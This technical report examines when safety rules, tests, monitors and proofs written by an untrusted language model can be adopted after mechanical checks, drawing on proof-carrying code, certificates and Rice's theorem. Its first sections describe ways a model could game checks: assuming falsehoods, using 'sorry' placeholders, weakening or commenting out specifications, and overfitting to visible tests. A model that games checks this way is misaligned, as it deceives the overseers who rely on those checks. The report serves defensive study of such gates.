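# Adopting Safety Rules, Tests and Specifications Written by an Untrusted Model After Mechanical Checks

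## Model-written safety artifacts and the checks that admit them

A safety artifact is a rule, monitor, test, specification or proof meant to prevent or detect unsafe behaviour in ordinary software or an AI system. Engineers long wrote these artifacts by hand, but language models now write them too. In a keynote to a programming-languages conference, Kim (2026) called validation the new bottleneck in AI and noted that models generate specifications as well as code.

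A model-written artifact can contain accidental mistakes, be better suited to passing inspection than to serving its purpose, or, in the worst case, be sabotage. An organisation that does not trust the model could have experts read everything it writes, but it is faster to run a deterministic program over each artifact and adopt whatever the program accepts. Such a program always gives the same artifact the same verdict, and it does not rely on a second model that might share the first one's mistakes. Whether acceptance justifies adoption depends on exactly what the program establishes, which may be very different from what the organisation wanted.

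### A sorting function and three artifacts

Suppose a hospital's software keeps a list of open alarms, each with an urgency number, and a function sorts the list by that number. A team asks a model for three artifacts to guard that function. The model writes a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do, which requires that for every input, no number in the output is larger than the one after it. It writes a test that runs the function on [3, 1, 2] and passes if the output is in order. It also writes a runtime monitor, which inspects the output of every call in live use and raises an error if two neighbouring numbers are out of order.

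Now suppose someone swaps in a function that ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no adjacent elements to be out of order, so the specification holds, the test passes, the monitor reports nothing, and the ward sees no alarms. Teachers know this trap well. The "sorted" check in course notes from Northeastern University returns true on an empty list, and the notes pair it with a comparison of how often each element occurs before and after sorting. Another set of course notes, *Week 9*, gives the full specification in the proof language Lean. The output must be sorted, and it must be a permutation of the input, with the same elements the same number of times. Both conditions are necessary, because a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the permutation condition without sorting anything.

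The model is the *producer*, the untrusted author of the artifacts. Suppose the team's own program parses the three artifacts, checks their types, and runs them against the sorting function now in service, which happens to be correct. That program is the *checker*. The *gate* is the whole procedure for admitting an artifact into use, including choices that no checker makes. For example, *Nothing Breaks* (2026) proposes a gate that blocks or escalates an AI agent's edit to a configuration file unless every condition that held before the edit still holds after it. A program can check whether each condition holds, but people have to choose which conditions to include. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a framework for agent-written software in which a human makes the final release decision.

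The *property* is what a checker establishes when it accepts artifacts. For the hospital team, the property is that the artifacts are well-formed and the team's present sorting function satisfies them. The checker is correct about this, but the team wanted artifacts that a bad function would not satisfy.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an artifact that lacks the property, and *complete* if it never rejects one that has it. Soundness alone is cheap: as Namjoshi and Zuck point out in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a checker that rejects everything is trivially sound. It is also always relative to the property. Accepting a bad artifact is a *false acceptance* and rejecting a good one is a *false rejection*, and a perfectly sound checker commits a false acceptance whenever the property is a poor stand-in for "good". (Some researchers apply the two words to specifications,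 and in opposite senses. For Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, a sound specification rejects no correct program; for Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, it admits no wrong behaviour.)

When a property is slow to check from scratch, the producer can supply a *certificate*, extra data that makes checking easy. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes algorithms that return a witness with each output, which the user can check without trusting the algorithm. Namjoshi and Zuck work through the standard example, sorting. Checking that an output is in order takes one pass, but checking directly that it is a permutation of the input is about as hard as sorting. The sorting function therefore also returns a list π, where π(i) is the position in the input *a* of the i-th output element *b*(i). For input [3, 1, 2] and output [1,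 2, 3], the certificate is [2, 3, 1]. The checker confirms that *b*(i) = *a*(π(i)) for every i, marking off each position as it goes and rejecting the output if a position falls outside the list or appears twice. It also confirms that the output is as long as the input, since otherwise an empty output would pass. These checks take time proportional to the length of the list.

A *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to be valid. In the sorting example, it contains the checker, the compiler and machine that run it, and the written definition of sorting. It excludes the sorting function, which can be convoluted or even malicious without making an acceptance invalid. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and lists the full base: the policy on what the agent may do, the mapping from modelled events to real effects, the verifier and compiler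 for the Dafny language, and a small piece of connecting code. It explicitly excludes the AI model, its prompts and its training.

A specification or test is *vacuous* if it demands so little that wrong programs also satisfy it. Wang and colleagues test for two extreme forms, a precondition that no input meets and a postcondition that every output meets. A screen for these extremes would not flag the postcondition "the output is sorted", because it rules out some outputs, such as [3, 2, 1]. A *mutant* is a copy of a program with a small deliberate fault, and engineers use mutants to check whether a test or specification detects such faults. The model's test detects a mutant of the alarm function that sorts in descending order but misses one that drops the last element.

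### The ladder of cheap checks

Checkers range from a parser that runs in milliseconds to a proof checker that needs a full formal proof. The last column gives the result for the model's three artifacts, which require only sortedness.

| Check | What acceptance establishes | Sorted-only artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text is well-formed in its language | Pass |
| Type checking | Operations receive the kinds of data they can handle | Pass |
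| Schema check | The required fields are present and hold permitted values | Pass |
| Running tests | The behaviour is right on the listed inputs | Pass, when run on a correct function |
| Replay over recorded behaviour | The artifact gives acceptable verdicts on past cases | Pass, if the records come from a healthy system |
| Mutation testing | The artifact notices the particular faults planted | Fail, if some mutant loses elements |
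| Proof checking | A stated theorem follows from stated assumptions, for every input it covers | Pass |

Although proof checking ranks highest because it covers all inputs, it accepts the faulty specification just as the parser does. The proof is valid because the correct sorting function does produce sorted output, but covering more inputs does not make the specification require more for each one.

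Type checking can rule out a class of behaviour as well as typing errors. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a safe mode for agent-written code in which the compiler rejects unsafe language features. A schema check guarantees less. It can ensure that a monitor's configuration names an action to take on failure, but not that the monitor looks for the right failure.

Lahiri sorts behavioural checks by how much they cover. Tests cover finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover each execution that happens, and proofs cover all possible inputs. Replay belongs with tests, since the team runs the new monitor over a limited set of logged calls, say a month's worth, and looks at when it would have fired. If the logs come from a working system, a monitor that stays silent has shown only that it rarely raises false alarms, and one that can never fire would get a perfect score.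 Replay gives evidence about detection only when the logs include labelled faults.

Mutation testing directly measures whether tests or specifications detect faults. The method in Ji's thesis changes a program and checks whether the variant still conforms to the original specification, which can expose a gap in the specification if it does. The result depends on the choice of mutants, and a surviving mutant does not always reveal a weakness. For example, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal" in a simple sorting loop over plain integers makes it swap equal neighbours. This doesn't change the output, so no fair test would reject the change.

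A proof checker can also catch the weak specification if the gate requires a proof of a different theorem. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, had agents write small test programs and prove, from a library's specification alone, that each test must succeed. For a sorting library, the test sorts [3, 1, 2], and the proof must show that the specification allows only [1, 2, 3] as the result. If the specification requires only that the output be sorted, no such proof exists, because it also permits the empty list.

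### Where an accepted artifact can still be unsafe

*The checker has a bug.* Many verifiers rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bit-vectors and similar data has a solution. Namjoshi and Zuck note that people tend to trust these solvers even though they have bugs, and suggest running each certificate through several of them. Proof assistants, which concentrate the critical work in a small kernel, have also accepted false proofs.

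*The artifact bypasses the checker.* Verification languages contain constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. Some uses are legitimate. The placeholder "sorry" marks a missing argument in an unfinished Lean proof, and the safe mode in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* has a marker that exempts a library module once a programmer has verified it by other means. But an untrusted model could use such a construct to get any claim accepted. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had models write programs and proofs to fit given specifications, and had to guard against several ways around the checker: assuming a falsehood, from which every claim follows; using "sorry"; and rewriting the specification so that it demands only "true". They scanned the models' text for bypasses and locked the specification against edits. They also anticipated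 that a model could comment out the specification by opening a comment in the block before it and closing it in the block after, though no model tried this.

*The property is wrong or too weak.* The alarm example is invented, but Bursuc and colleagues found a similar real case. One of their tasks asked for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and a model's program returned the empty list, with a proof that Lean accepted. The specification stated that a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input *and* occurs once in the result. For an empty result both sides are false for every number, so the equivalence holds. The proof was valid, but the specification put "occurs once" on the wrong side of the equivalence, which allowed the program to omit any number. A proof checker cannot detect this error because, as Lahiri puts it, the user is the only authority on whether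 a specification is correct. This failure may be more common when models write the specification themselves. The essay *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* reports that they tend to state obvious properties and miss the subtle ones that make formal methods worthwhile, such as those that fail only through concurrency.

*The artifact fits only the cases checked.* A sorting function that only looks up [3, 1, 2] in a table and returns [1, 2, 3] would pass a test of that one list, which is overfitting to the check. Specifications can overfit too. Swamy and Lahiri warn that an agent that writes both the specification and its small tests might constrain the output only for three-element lists. They had not seen this happen, and the gaps they found came from weak specifications, but they suggest giving the tests to a separate agent and hiding them from the one that writes the specification. Sion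 and April explain the pressure to overfit. If the producer can stop once the visible tests pass, any program that passes is good enough, and far more programs pass than are correct. Overfitting can also happen without that pressure. In an example from *The Specification Spectrum*, the developer and the model forget the same edge case, so the test passes on broken code.

### Adding a safeguard and replacing one

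How much harm any of these failures does depends on what other safeguards are in place. Suppose the hospital already has a monitor that compares the number of alarms going into the sorting function with the number coming out. If the team adds the model's sorted-only monitor, a fault escapes only when both monitors miss it, as when the function turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1]. In general, if the old safeguard misses the faults in a set *O* and the new one misses those in *N*, the faults that escape both are the overlap of *O* and *N*. This overlap can never be larger than *O*, so even a useless addition leaves detection no worse than before. If the team instead retires the old monitor because the new one passed the gate, every fault in *N* escapes, including those that drop alarms but leave the rest sorted, which the old monitor would have caught.

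Existing software uses checks made before code runs either to supplement runtime checks or to replace them. In Move, a language for blockchain programs, a static verifier checks code first, and the system described in *Defense-in-Depth Runtime Safety in Move* (2026) repeats safety checks while the code runs. To save time, operators waive the runtime checks for a small set of trusted modules, but they require those modules to be compiled from source so that the compiler serves as the other layer. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee instead use proof-carrying code to replace runtime checks. Once a proof is accepted, the foreign code it covers runs in the operating system without them.

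Adding an artifact is not always harmless. A monitor that can halt the system can do damage by halting it wrongly. A new rule that *permits* something is added to the rule file, but in effect it replaces the default refusal. An added artifact can also become a replacement over time, if people see a row of accepted checks and stop doing the inspection they used to do.

### What the available evidence can show

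A proof can establish what follows when a sound checker accepts an artifact, and the result holds for every producer, even a hostile one, because the theorem assumes nothing about the producer. The proof leaves open whether a particular deployed checker is sound and whether it checks the right property. In controlled experiments, researchers who already know the right answers can measure how many accepted artifacts are bad, but the result is specific to the models, tasks and prompts they chose. Systems in use show whether a check works on real code and whether engineers keep the artifacts it accepts, but their records don't include faults that nobody noticed. Case reports show that a failure can happen and often trace how it happened step by step, but they don't show how common it is.

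## What proof-carrying code guarantees in theory

In the 1990s, operating-system designers wanted to let applications install small programs inside the kernel, where they run fastest. A fault in such a program can corrupt the whole machine. The kernel could check every memory access as the program runs, which is slow, or accept only code with a trusted digital signature. But a signature shows only where code came from, not whether it is safe. Necula and Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that it is safe. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed. The check does not depend on who wrote the program or the proof, which makes the scheme an early and unusually clean case of adopting an untrusted producer's work after a mechanical check.

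### From a safety policy to a checked proof

The *host* is the system that will run the code. Its designers publish a safety policy made up of a precondition, a set of proof rules and a *verification-condition generator*. The precondition describes the state in which the host will start the program, including which register holds which address. The generator converts a program into a logical formula, the *safety predicate*. If that formula is true, the program never breaks the policy. The proof rules, which include axioms about arithmetic, define what counts as a proof of the formula.

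To design the generator, Necula and Lee first described an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha processor that checks every memory access. Reading from address *a* requires rd(*a*), meaning that *a* is safe to read, and writing to it requires wr(*a*). If a check fails, the machine has no next state and gets stuck. A safe program is one that never gets stuck. The real Alpha makes no such checks, but if a proof shows that they would all succeed, the program behaves the same way on both machines, so the real one doesn't need them.

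Their first example is a table inside the operating system with one entry per process. An entry consists of a tag word and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. A process may install code that reads both words of its own entry, but the code may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the code starts, register r0 holds the address of the entry. If M(*a*) stands for the contents of memory at address *a*, the precondition is

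rd(r0), and rd(r0 + 8), and if M(r0) ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8),

together with a clause that r0 holds a valid 64-bit value. The sample program adds one to the data word when it is allowed to. The generator starts at the last line and works upwards, computing what must hold just before each line.

| Line | Effect | What must hold before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 ← r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8), rd(r0 + 8 − 8), and if M(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8) |
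| 2 | r0 ← M(r0 + 8) | rd(r0 + 8), rd(r1 − 8), and if M(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 3 | r2 ← M(r1 − 8) | rd(r1 − 8), and if M(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 4 | r0 ← r0 + 1 | if r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, go to line 7 | if r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 6 | M(r1) ← r0 | wr(r1) |
| 7 | return | nothing |

Each read or write adds a requirement on its address. Each assignment replaces its register with the assigned expression in the conditions below it. The safety predicate then states that for every value of r0 and every state of memory, the precondition implies the condition in the top row. The proof is short because r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0, so every requirement in the top row matches a clause of the precondition. Even that equation needs a proof rule, because the Alpha's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴ and the equation holds only for valid register values.

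The producer runs a theorem prover to find this proof and ships it with the machine code. The host extracts the code, computes the safety predicate itself, and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula. The check uses the Logical Framework (LF), a small typed language for writing down logics, in which every formula *A* has a type whose members are the proofs of *A*. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a rule of logic written as a constant that takes a proof of "*A* implies *B*" and a proof of *A*, and yields a proof of *B*. A type checker confirms the inference by confirming that the two arguments have the right types. Necula and Lee's type checker was about five pages of C and validated the proof for the table example in 1.4 milliseconds.

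The safety theorem for proof-carrying code defines what acceptance guarantees. If the safety predicate has a proof under the published rules, and the host starts the program in a state that satisfies the precondition, then every state the program reaches is either a normal return, in which any postcondition in the policy holds, or a state from which the program can take another step. The program therefore never gets stuck, so it never makes a forbidden access.

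The single upward pass works because the example only jumps forwards. For a loop, the producer also has to supply an invariant, a statement that holds each time execution reaches the top of the loop. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the formula to be proved then states that the invariant holds on first entry, that each pass round the loop preserves it, and that it implies whatever the code after the loop needs. The host does not have to trust the invariant, because the producer cannot prove the formula if the invariant is false.

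### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether an application wants it. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. The filter also had to leave certain registers alone and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it terminates. They wrote four filters in hand-tuned assembly language. Researchers have since returned to the idea of proof-carrying code for programs loaded into the Linux kernel.

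| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Whole binary (bytes) | Proof checking (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The binaries include the proof and a table for decoding it. The proof was about three times as large as the code. On a 175-megahertz machine, finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help, and checking one was thousands of times faster.

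After that one-off check, the filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones in the standard interpreter, which tests each memory access as it happens. They also ran about 25% faster than filters with memory checks inserted into the machine code. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and 28,000 compared with inserted checks. At the measured network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, that takes roughly one second and half a minute, respectively.

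These figures measure overhead on short programs without loops, written by the scheme's designers. They called their theorem prover a toy and sometimes had to add new facts about arithmetic to it. The proof for a separate 39-instruction checksum routine, which contained a loop, took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but the researchers had to write the loop invariant by hand. They also warned that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with program size, though none of theirs had. The experiment did not include an attack on the checker, and the scheme's security depends on the theorem.

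### Why tampering is harmless

Suppose an attacker intercepts the table program on its way to the host and deletes line 5, so that the program writes the data word whatever the tag is. The host computes the safety predicate from the code it received, so the new predicate requires wr(r0 + 8) to hold unconditionally. The old proof doesn't prove this, and the attacker couldn't write a new one, because the precondition grants write access only when the tag is not zero.

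If the attacker alters only the proof, the result either fails to type-check, proves a different formula, or is another valid proof of the code's safety predicate. If the attacker rewrites both the code and the proof, the host accepts them only if the new proof establishes the new code's safety predicate. In that case, the safety theorem applies to the new code as it did to the old.

Some changes go undetected. Suppose the attacker edits line 4 so that it adds 2 instead of 1. None of the conditions below line 4 contain r0, so the safety predicate does not change, the original proof is still valid, and the host runs the altered program. That program reads and writes only where the policy permits, but it stores the wrong number. Necula and Lee describe any alteration as "either detected or harmless", but "harmless" is true only in the sense that the policy still holds.

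A model that writes both the program and the proof has no more power than this attacker, whatever its motives.

### Other ways to check work without trusting its author

The proof assistant LCF, from the 1970s, dealt with untrusted provers in another way. As Appel and colleagues explain, LCF made "theorem" an abstract data type whose values only a small proof kernel can create, by applying one rule of logic at a time. The rest of the system can be large and full of bugs, since a buggy search procedure can fail to produce a theorem but cannot produce a false one. Isabelle/HOL, a widely used proof assistant, still works this way. The kernel checks each step while the prover runs, so the system need not produce a finished proof that can be sent elsewhere. Proof-carrying code moves the search to the producer's machine and makes the proof a piece of data, so the host can check it without running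 the producer's prover.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's *program checkers*, from the late 1980s, test a single answer from an untrusted program by using random choices and further queries to the same program. Their best-known example concerns graph isomorphism. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program reports that networks G and H are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and queries the program on whether the result is isomorphic to G. A correct program answers yes for a shuffled G and no for a shuffled H. If G and H are really isomorphic, shuffled copies of the two are indistinguishable, so the program's answers are no better than chance and its probability of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. The check needs no certificate, but its result is probabilistic and it must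 run again for every answer, whereas a host checks a proof-carrying program once for all its future runs.

Certifying algorithms, such as the sorting function that returns a permutation with its output, also justify one answer at a time. They supply data instead of answering more questions, so the checker can be deterministic. The data is most valuable for negative answers. For example, a program might test whether a network's nodes can be split into two groups with links only between the groups. It returns the groups if they exist, and otherwise returns a closed loop with an odd number of links, which proves that no such split exists.

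In translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced in 1998, the untrusted program is a compiler or other translator. A validator compares each compiled program with its source and tries to prove that the two agree. This avoids having to prove the compiler correct for every program, a huge task that must be redone whenever the compiler changes. An ordinary compiler provides no certificate, so the validator may have to work out how the two programs correspond. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applied the method to one translation step inside Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, in a project where AI agents also wrote the checkers.

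### A certificate checked line by line

Solvers for logical formulas show how a certificate removes the need to search. When a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it can return values for the variables, which anyone can check by substituting them into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" result comes with no such values to check. Yet Philipp points out that many security analyses state their strongest results this way, for instance when "unsatisfiable" means that no attack path exists.

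Take a formula with two true-or-false variables, *x* and *y*, and four clauses that must all hold:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

No assignment satisfies all four. A reader can confirm this by trying all four combinations of values, but a formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ combinations. LRAT, a certificate format introduced in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), records a derivation instead. Each step adds a clause that follows from the earlier ones, with a hint listing the clauses that show why. The derivation ends with the empty clause, which contains no alternatives and so can never be true. With *x* written as 1, the full certificate for this formula is two lines:

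```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first number on each line labels the new clause. The clause's contents run up to the first 0, and the hints run from there to the last 0. So the first line adds clause 5, which is "*x*", with the hints 1 and 2. The second line adds the empty clause as clause 6, with the hints 5, 3 and 4.

The checker tests a step by assuming that the new clause is false and looking for a contradiction. It uses unit propagation, which *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) defines as the repeated use of clauses that have only one possible literal left. (A literal is a variable or its negation.) For clause 5, the checker assumes that *x* is false. The first clause in the hint is clause 1, "*x* or *y*", so *y* must be true. The next is clause 2, "*x* or not *y*", but both of its alternatives are now false. This contradiction means that *x* must be true, so the checker adds clause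 5 to its list.

Clause 6 is the empty clause, which has nothing to negate, so the checker starts with no assumption. Clause 5 makes *x* true. Clause 3, "not *x* or *y*", then makes *y* true, which makes clause 4, "not *x* or not *y*", false. The contradiction arose without any assumption, so the original formula has no solution.

The checker never had to choose anything. For each clause in a hint, it confirmed that exactly one alternative was still open and recorded that alternative as true, until it reached a last clause with none open. An older format, DRAT, omits the hints, so its checkers have to search the formula for clauses that propagate. In the LRAT work, an existing DRAT checker does this search and writes out the hints. That DRAT checker doesn't need to be trusted, because a wrong hint makes the step fail. If the hint for clause 5 had been "1, 3", for example, the checker would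 have found clause 3 already true and rejected the certificate. Bad hints can therefore make the checker reject a valid proof, but they can't make it accept an invalid one. Full LRAT also permits a kind of step that may discard some solutions of the formula. Such a step never discards the last solution, so it is still sound for proving unsatisfiability.

Necula used untrusted hints to shrink the certificates in proof-carrying code. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) reports that his earlier compact proofs were about four times as large as the programs they covered. In a later system, the checker ran a small proof-search engine, and the producer sent a string of bits recording which branches of the search would fail. The string was about one eighth the size of the machine code, not counting the Java class files that the system also needed. If the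 string is wrong, the checker follows the wrong branches and finds no proof.

### What the host still had to trust

The five easily audited pages of C were only part of the trusted base. Wu and colleagues counted the lines that had to be correct in Necula's later checker and in *foundational* proof-carrying code, a version that Appel's group at Princeton built to make the trusted base as small as possible.

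| Trusted component | Necula's later checker | Foundational version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification-condition generator | 23,000 | none |
| Proof checker | 1,400 | 803 |
| Search engine for compact proofs | 800 | none |
| Typing rules accepted as axioms | 700 | none |
| Axioms and definitions of logic and arithmetic | not counted separately | 295 |
| Description of the processor | not counted separately | 1,465 |
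| Definition of safety | not counted separately | 105 |
| Total lines | about 26,000 | 2,668 |

A mistake in the generator could produce a formula that is true of an unsafe program, and a valid proof of that formula would then let the program in. The axioms carry a similar risk. Necula admitted that he and his colleagues had chosen their arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly", adding more as needed. A policy for a real language also needs many rules, about 150 for Java according to a later textbook chapter by Necula, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*.

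In *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel and Felty (1999) showed how to do without trusted typing rules. Necula's system had an axiom that if address *v* holds a pair, the host may let a program read the words at *v* and *v* + 1. Appel and Felty instead defined "*v* holds a pair" to mean that both words are readable and their contents have the right types. The rule is then a theorem, which the producer proves and the checker checks. They also defined each machine instruction's meaning in the logic instead of in the generator, which made the proofs longer but removed the need for a generator.

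Under Necula's scheme, the untrusted producer writes programs and the host's designers write the rules for judging them. The foundational version lets the producer write the rules too, because the host can check them against a fixed definition of safety. Proofs in the early prototype were around 1,000 times the size of the program, too large for real use. Wu and colleagues solved this by having the producer send a small type-checking program in which every rule comes with a proof of soundness. The host verifies the rules once, installs them, and can then check many programs with small certificates. This added only 366 lines to the trusted code. Necula had hoped for something like this in 1997, when he wrote that checkable proofs of such general theorems would let untrusted users define safety policies safely.

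### A false rule in Special J

Trusted rules proved to be a real danger in Special J, a compiler from Cedilla Systems that translated Java into machine code with safety proofs. Christopher League, working with Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov, found that one of its axioms was false. League (2002), in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, called the error a major security hole and said it had gone unnoticed for more than three years. Wu and colleagues also report that League and his co-authors showed one of Special J's typing rules to be unsound.

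The mistake was in Special J's rules for method calls. In Java, objects that share a declared class can have different versions of the same method. To run x.toString(), the compiled code fetches the address of toString from *x*'s method table and calls it with *x* as the argument. This call is safe because the method came from *x* and works with *x*'s memory layout. According to *Typed compilation of objects* (League, 2003), the object passed to the method must be the one that supplied it or have the same actual class. Special J's rules tracked only the declared class, so if *x* and *y* were both declared as plain objects, a program could fetch the method from *x*, call it on *y*, and still have a valid proof of safety.

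League worked out how to exploit this. Objects of one class contain a pointer to an array of bytes, and their toString method writes the number 42 into the array. Objects of a second class contain an ordinary integer in the same position. When a program takes toString from an object of the first class and calls it on an object of the second, the method treats the integer as an address and writes to memory near that address. An attacker can therefore control where the method writes by choosing the integer.

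The proof checker could have worked perfectly and still accepted the attacker's proof, since every step follows the published rules. An honest Java compiler always passes *x* to a method it took from *x*, so ordinary use would never have exposed the fault. That may be why it lasted so long. In the foundational version, the producer would have had to prove the rule from the definition of safety. No such proof exists if the logic is consistent, because the rule permits writes that the definition forbids.

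Even so, about 70% of the foundational version's trusted lines are definitions, mostly describing how the Sparc processor executes instructions. An error there would be as serious as the one in Special J. Appel and colleagues warn that "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem," so they insist that the host control both the axioms and the statement of the theorem.

### Safe programs that do nothing useful

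The guarantee also depends on the host's designers anticipating the right dangers. Necula and Lee's model of the Alpha processor deliberately leaves out caches and timing, so a program that leaks a secret through its running time can still carry a valid proof.

Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy places no requirement on a filter's result, because its postcondition is "true". A filter that consists of a single return instruction has a trivially true safety predicate, so its proof is very short, and the host would accept it even though it never looks at a packet. The host would also accept a filter that lets in every packet when the application requested only one port. A stronger postcondition can require more, and Necula and Lee suggest requiring code to release any lock it has taken before it returns. But to require that a filter select the right packets, the designers would have to state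 formally which packets are right, and they could get that specification wrong in all the usual ways.

A useless packet filter is a problem for the application that installed it but doesn't harm the operating system. But the reason for having a safety artifact is its usefulness. A hospital could require a proof that a model-written alarm monitor accesses only its own memory and always terminates, and a monitor that never raises an error would still pass.

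## The errors a cheap check must make, and how selection multiplies them

The packet-filter policy admitted useless filters because it required nothing of their results. Requiring the behaviour the team wants, such as sorting every list correctly, would mean the checker has to determine from the program alone whether it behaves that way. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checker can do this for arbitrary programs and always finish with a correct answer. His theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do and not how their text looks.

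### A harmless program that fails a type check

Rice's proof shows that a perfect checker cannot exist. Suppose a checker always halts and always reports correctly whether a program sorts. For any program A and input i, we can write a new program that runs A on i, discards the result, and then sorts its own input by a reliable method. The new program sorts correctly exactly when A halts on i, because otherwise it never reaches the sorting step, so the checker's answer would reveal whether A halts on i. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case, because another program could run the test on itself and then do the opposite of what the test predicted.

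A check that always halts must therefore reject some good programs, accept some bad ones, or both. According to course notes from the University of Oregon, an analysis can be any two of automatic, terminating and exact, but not all three. Patching mistakes as they turn up can't remove them all, because there are infinitely many. If a halting checker made only finitely many mistakes, a table of corrections would make it perfect, and no perfect checker exists.

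Type checkers give the plainest examples. The one for the language ML guarantees, among other things, that a running program never divides a number by a piece of text. Grossman (2011), in *Static vs. Dynamic Typing*, lists several functions that it rejects even though none of them would ever do this. One is:

`fun f2 x = if true then 0 else 4 div "hi"`

The function always returns 0, because the condition is always true and the faulty division never runs. The type checker rejects it anyway, since its rule for "if" requires both branches to type-check. A more sophisticated checker could ignore the unused branch when the condition is the word "true". Grossman's list also has a version with the condition `x <= abs x`, which holds for every number, so a checker would need some rules of arithmetic to accept it. A programmer could also use a condition whose truth depends on an unsolved problem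 in mathematics. Each improvement to the checker admits more harmless programs, but by Rice's theorem it will always reject some others.

The same checker is sound only for the errors on its list. The University of Washington's *CSE341, Fall 2011, Lecture 18 Summary* (2011) includes a function meant to raise a number to a power, but it adds where it should multiply. The function passes the type check because the type rules allow numbers to be added.

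A good checker can be right about nearly every program people actually write. Rice's theorem doesn't determine how often a checker errs, and it doesn't apply to checks on the text itself, such as whether a file parses or whether a line of an LRAT certificate follows from its hints.

### Three ways to live with the limit, and what each costs

A team can restrict the language until the property becomes decidable. Suppose the hospital's alarm rules may only compare current sensor readings with fixed numbers and join the comparisons with "and" and "or". An SMT solver can then determine exactly whether any set of readings makes two rules conflict. But the restriction makes some useful rules impossible to write. "Raise an alarm if the heart rate has risen three times in a row" depends on earlier readings, which this language can't refer to. Checking a decidable property can also be slow. The formulas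 that describe fixed-width machine arithmetic reduce to Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every case.

Requiring the producer to supply a certificate avoids restricting the language and makes the producer responsible for finding a proof. Sun and Su, in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*, propose this division for programs loaded into the Linux kernel. A solver outside the kernel does the NP-complete search for a proof, and the kernel checks the result in a single pass, in time linear in the proof's length. But the check also rejects a good artifact if its producer can't find a proof.

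A check that requires proofs can reject many good specifications. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts write and cross-review formal specifications for 164 small programming problems. They then had language models prove, in the proof assistant Rocq, that each specification accepts known correct pairs of input and output. Each proof covers a single concrete case, which is far easier than proving something about every input. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved the first case for 124 specifications but all the cases for only 50. Claude 4.5 Opus proved all the cases for 32, and GPT-4o for 12. A check that required all these proofs would therefore have rejected more than two thirds of the expert-written specifications, whichever of these models it used. The best of these models dates from late 2025 and newer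 ones probably do better, but a failed proof could still mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover is too weak.

The remaining option is to accept false rejections. Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a set of lecture slides, calls this conservative approximation and lists it alongside restricting the language. The designers of ML and of the Linux kernel's verifier both chose it. The verifier rejects some safe programs because it cannot always track how variables relate to one another. Human programmers have to rewrite correct code until the checker can follow it, and they resent this, which creates pressure for exemptions. A model rewrites without complaint, but each rewrite is another attempt to pass the check, and repeated attempts have their own drawbacks.

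Ordinary testing errs the other way: it seldom turns away a good program, but it lets some bad ones through.

### Why a checker cannot vouch for itself

A certificate is only as reliable as the checker that verifies it, and a team cannot get a machine-checked proof of the checker's soundness from the checker's own logic. Suppose the checker accepts proofs in a theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic. A soundness proof would establish that everything the checker accepts is true. The checker would then never accept a proof of 0 = 1, so T would be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. T therefore contains no such soundness proof unless T is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything and the proof is no evidence that the checker is sound.

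*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that one proof system trusts another about a statement φ if the first can prove "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true." Martin Löb's 1955 theorem sharpens the obstacle, because it shows that a system can trust itself in this sense about φ only when it can already prove φ.

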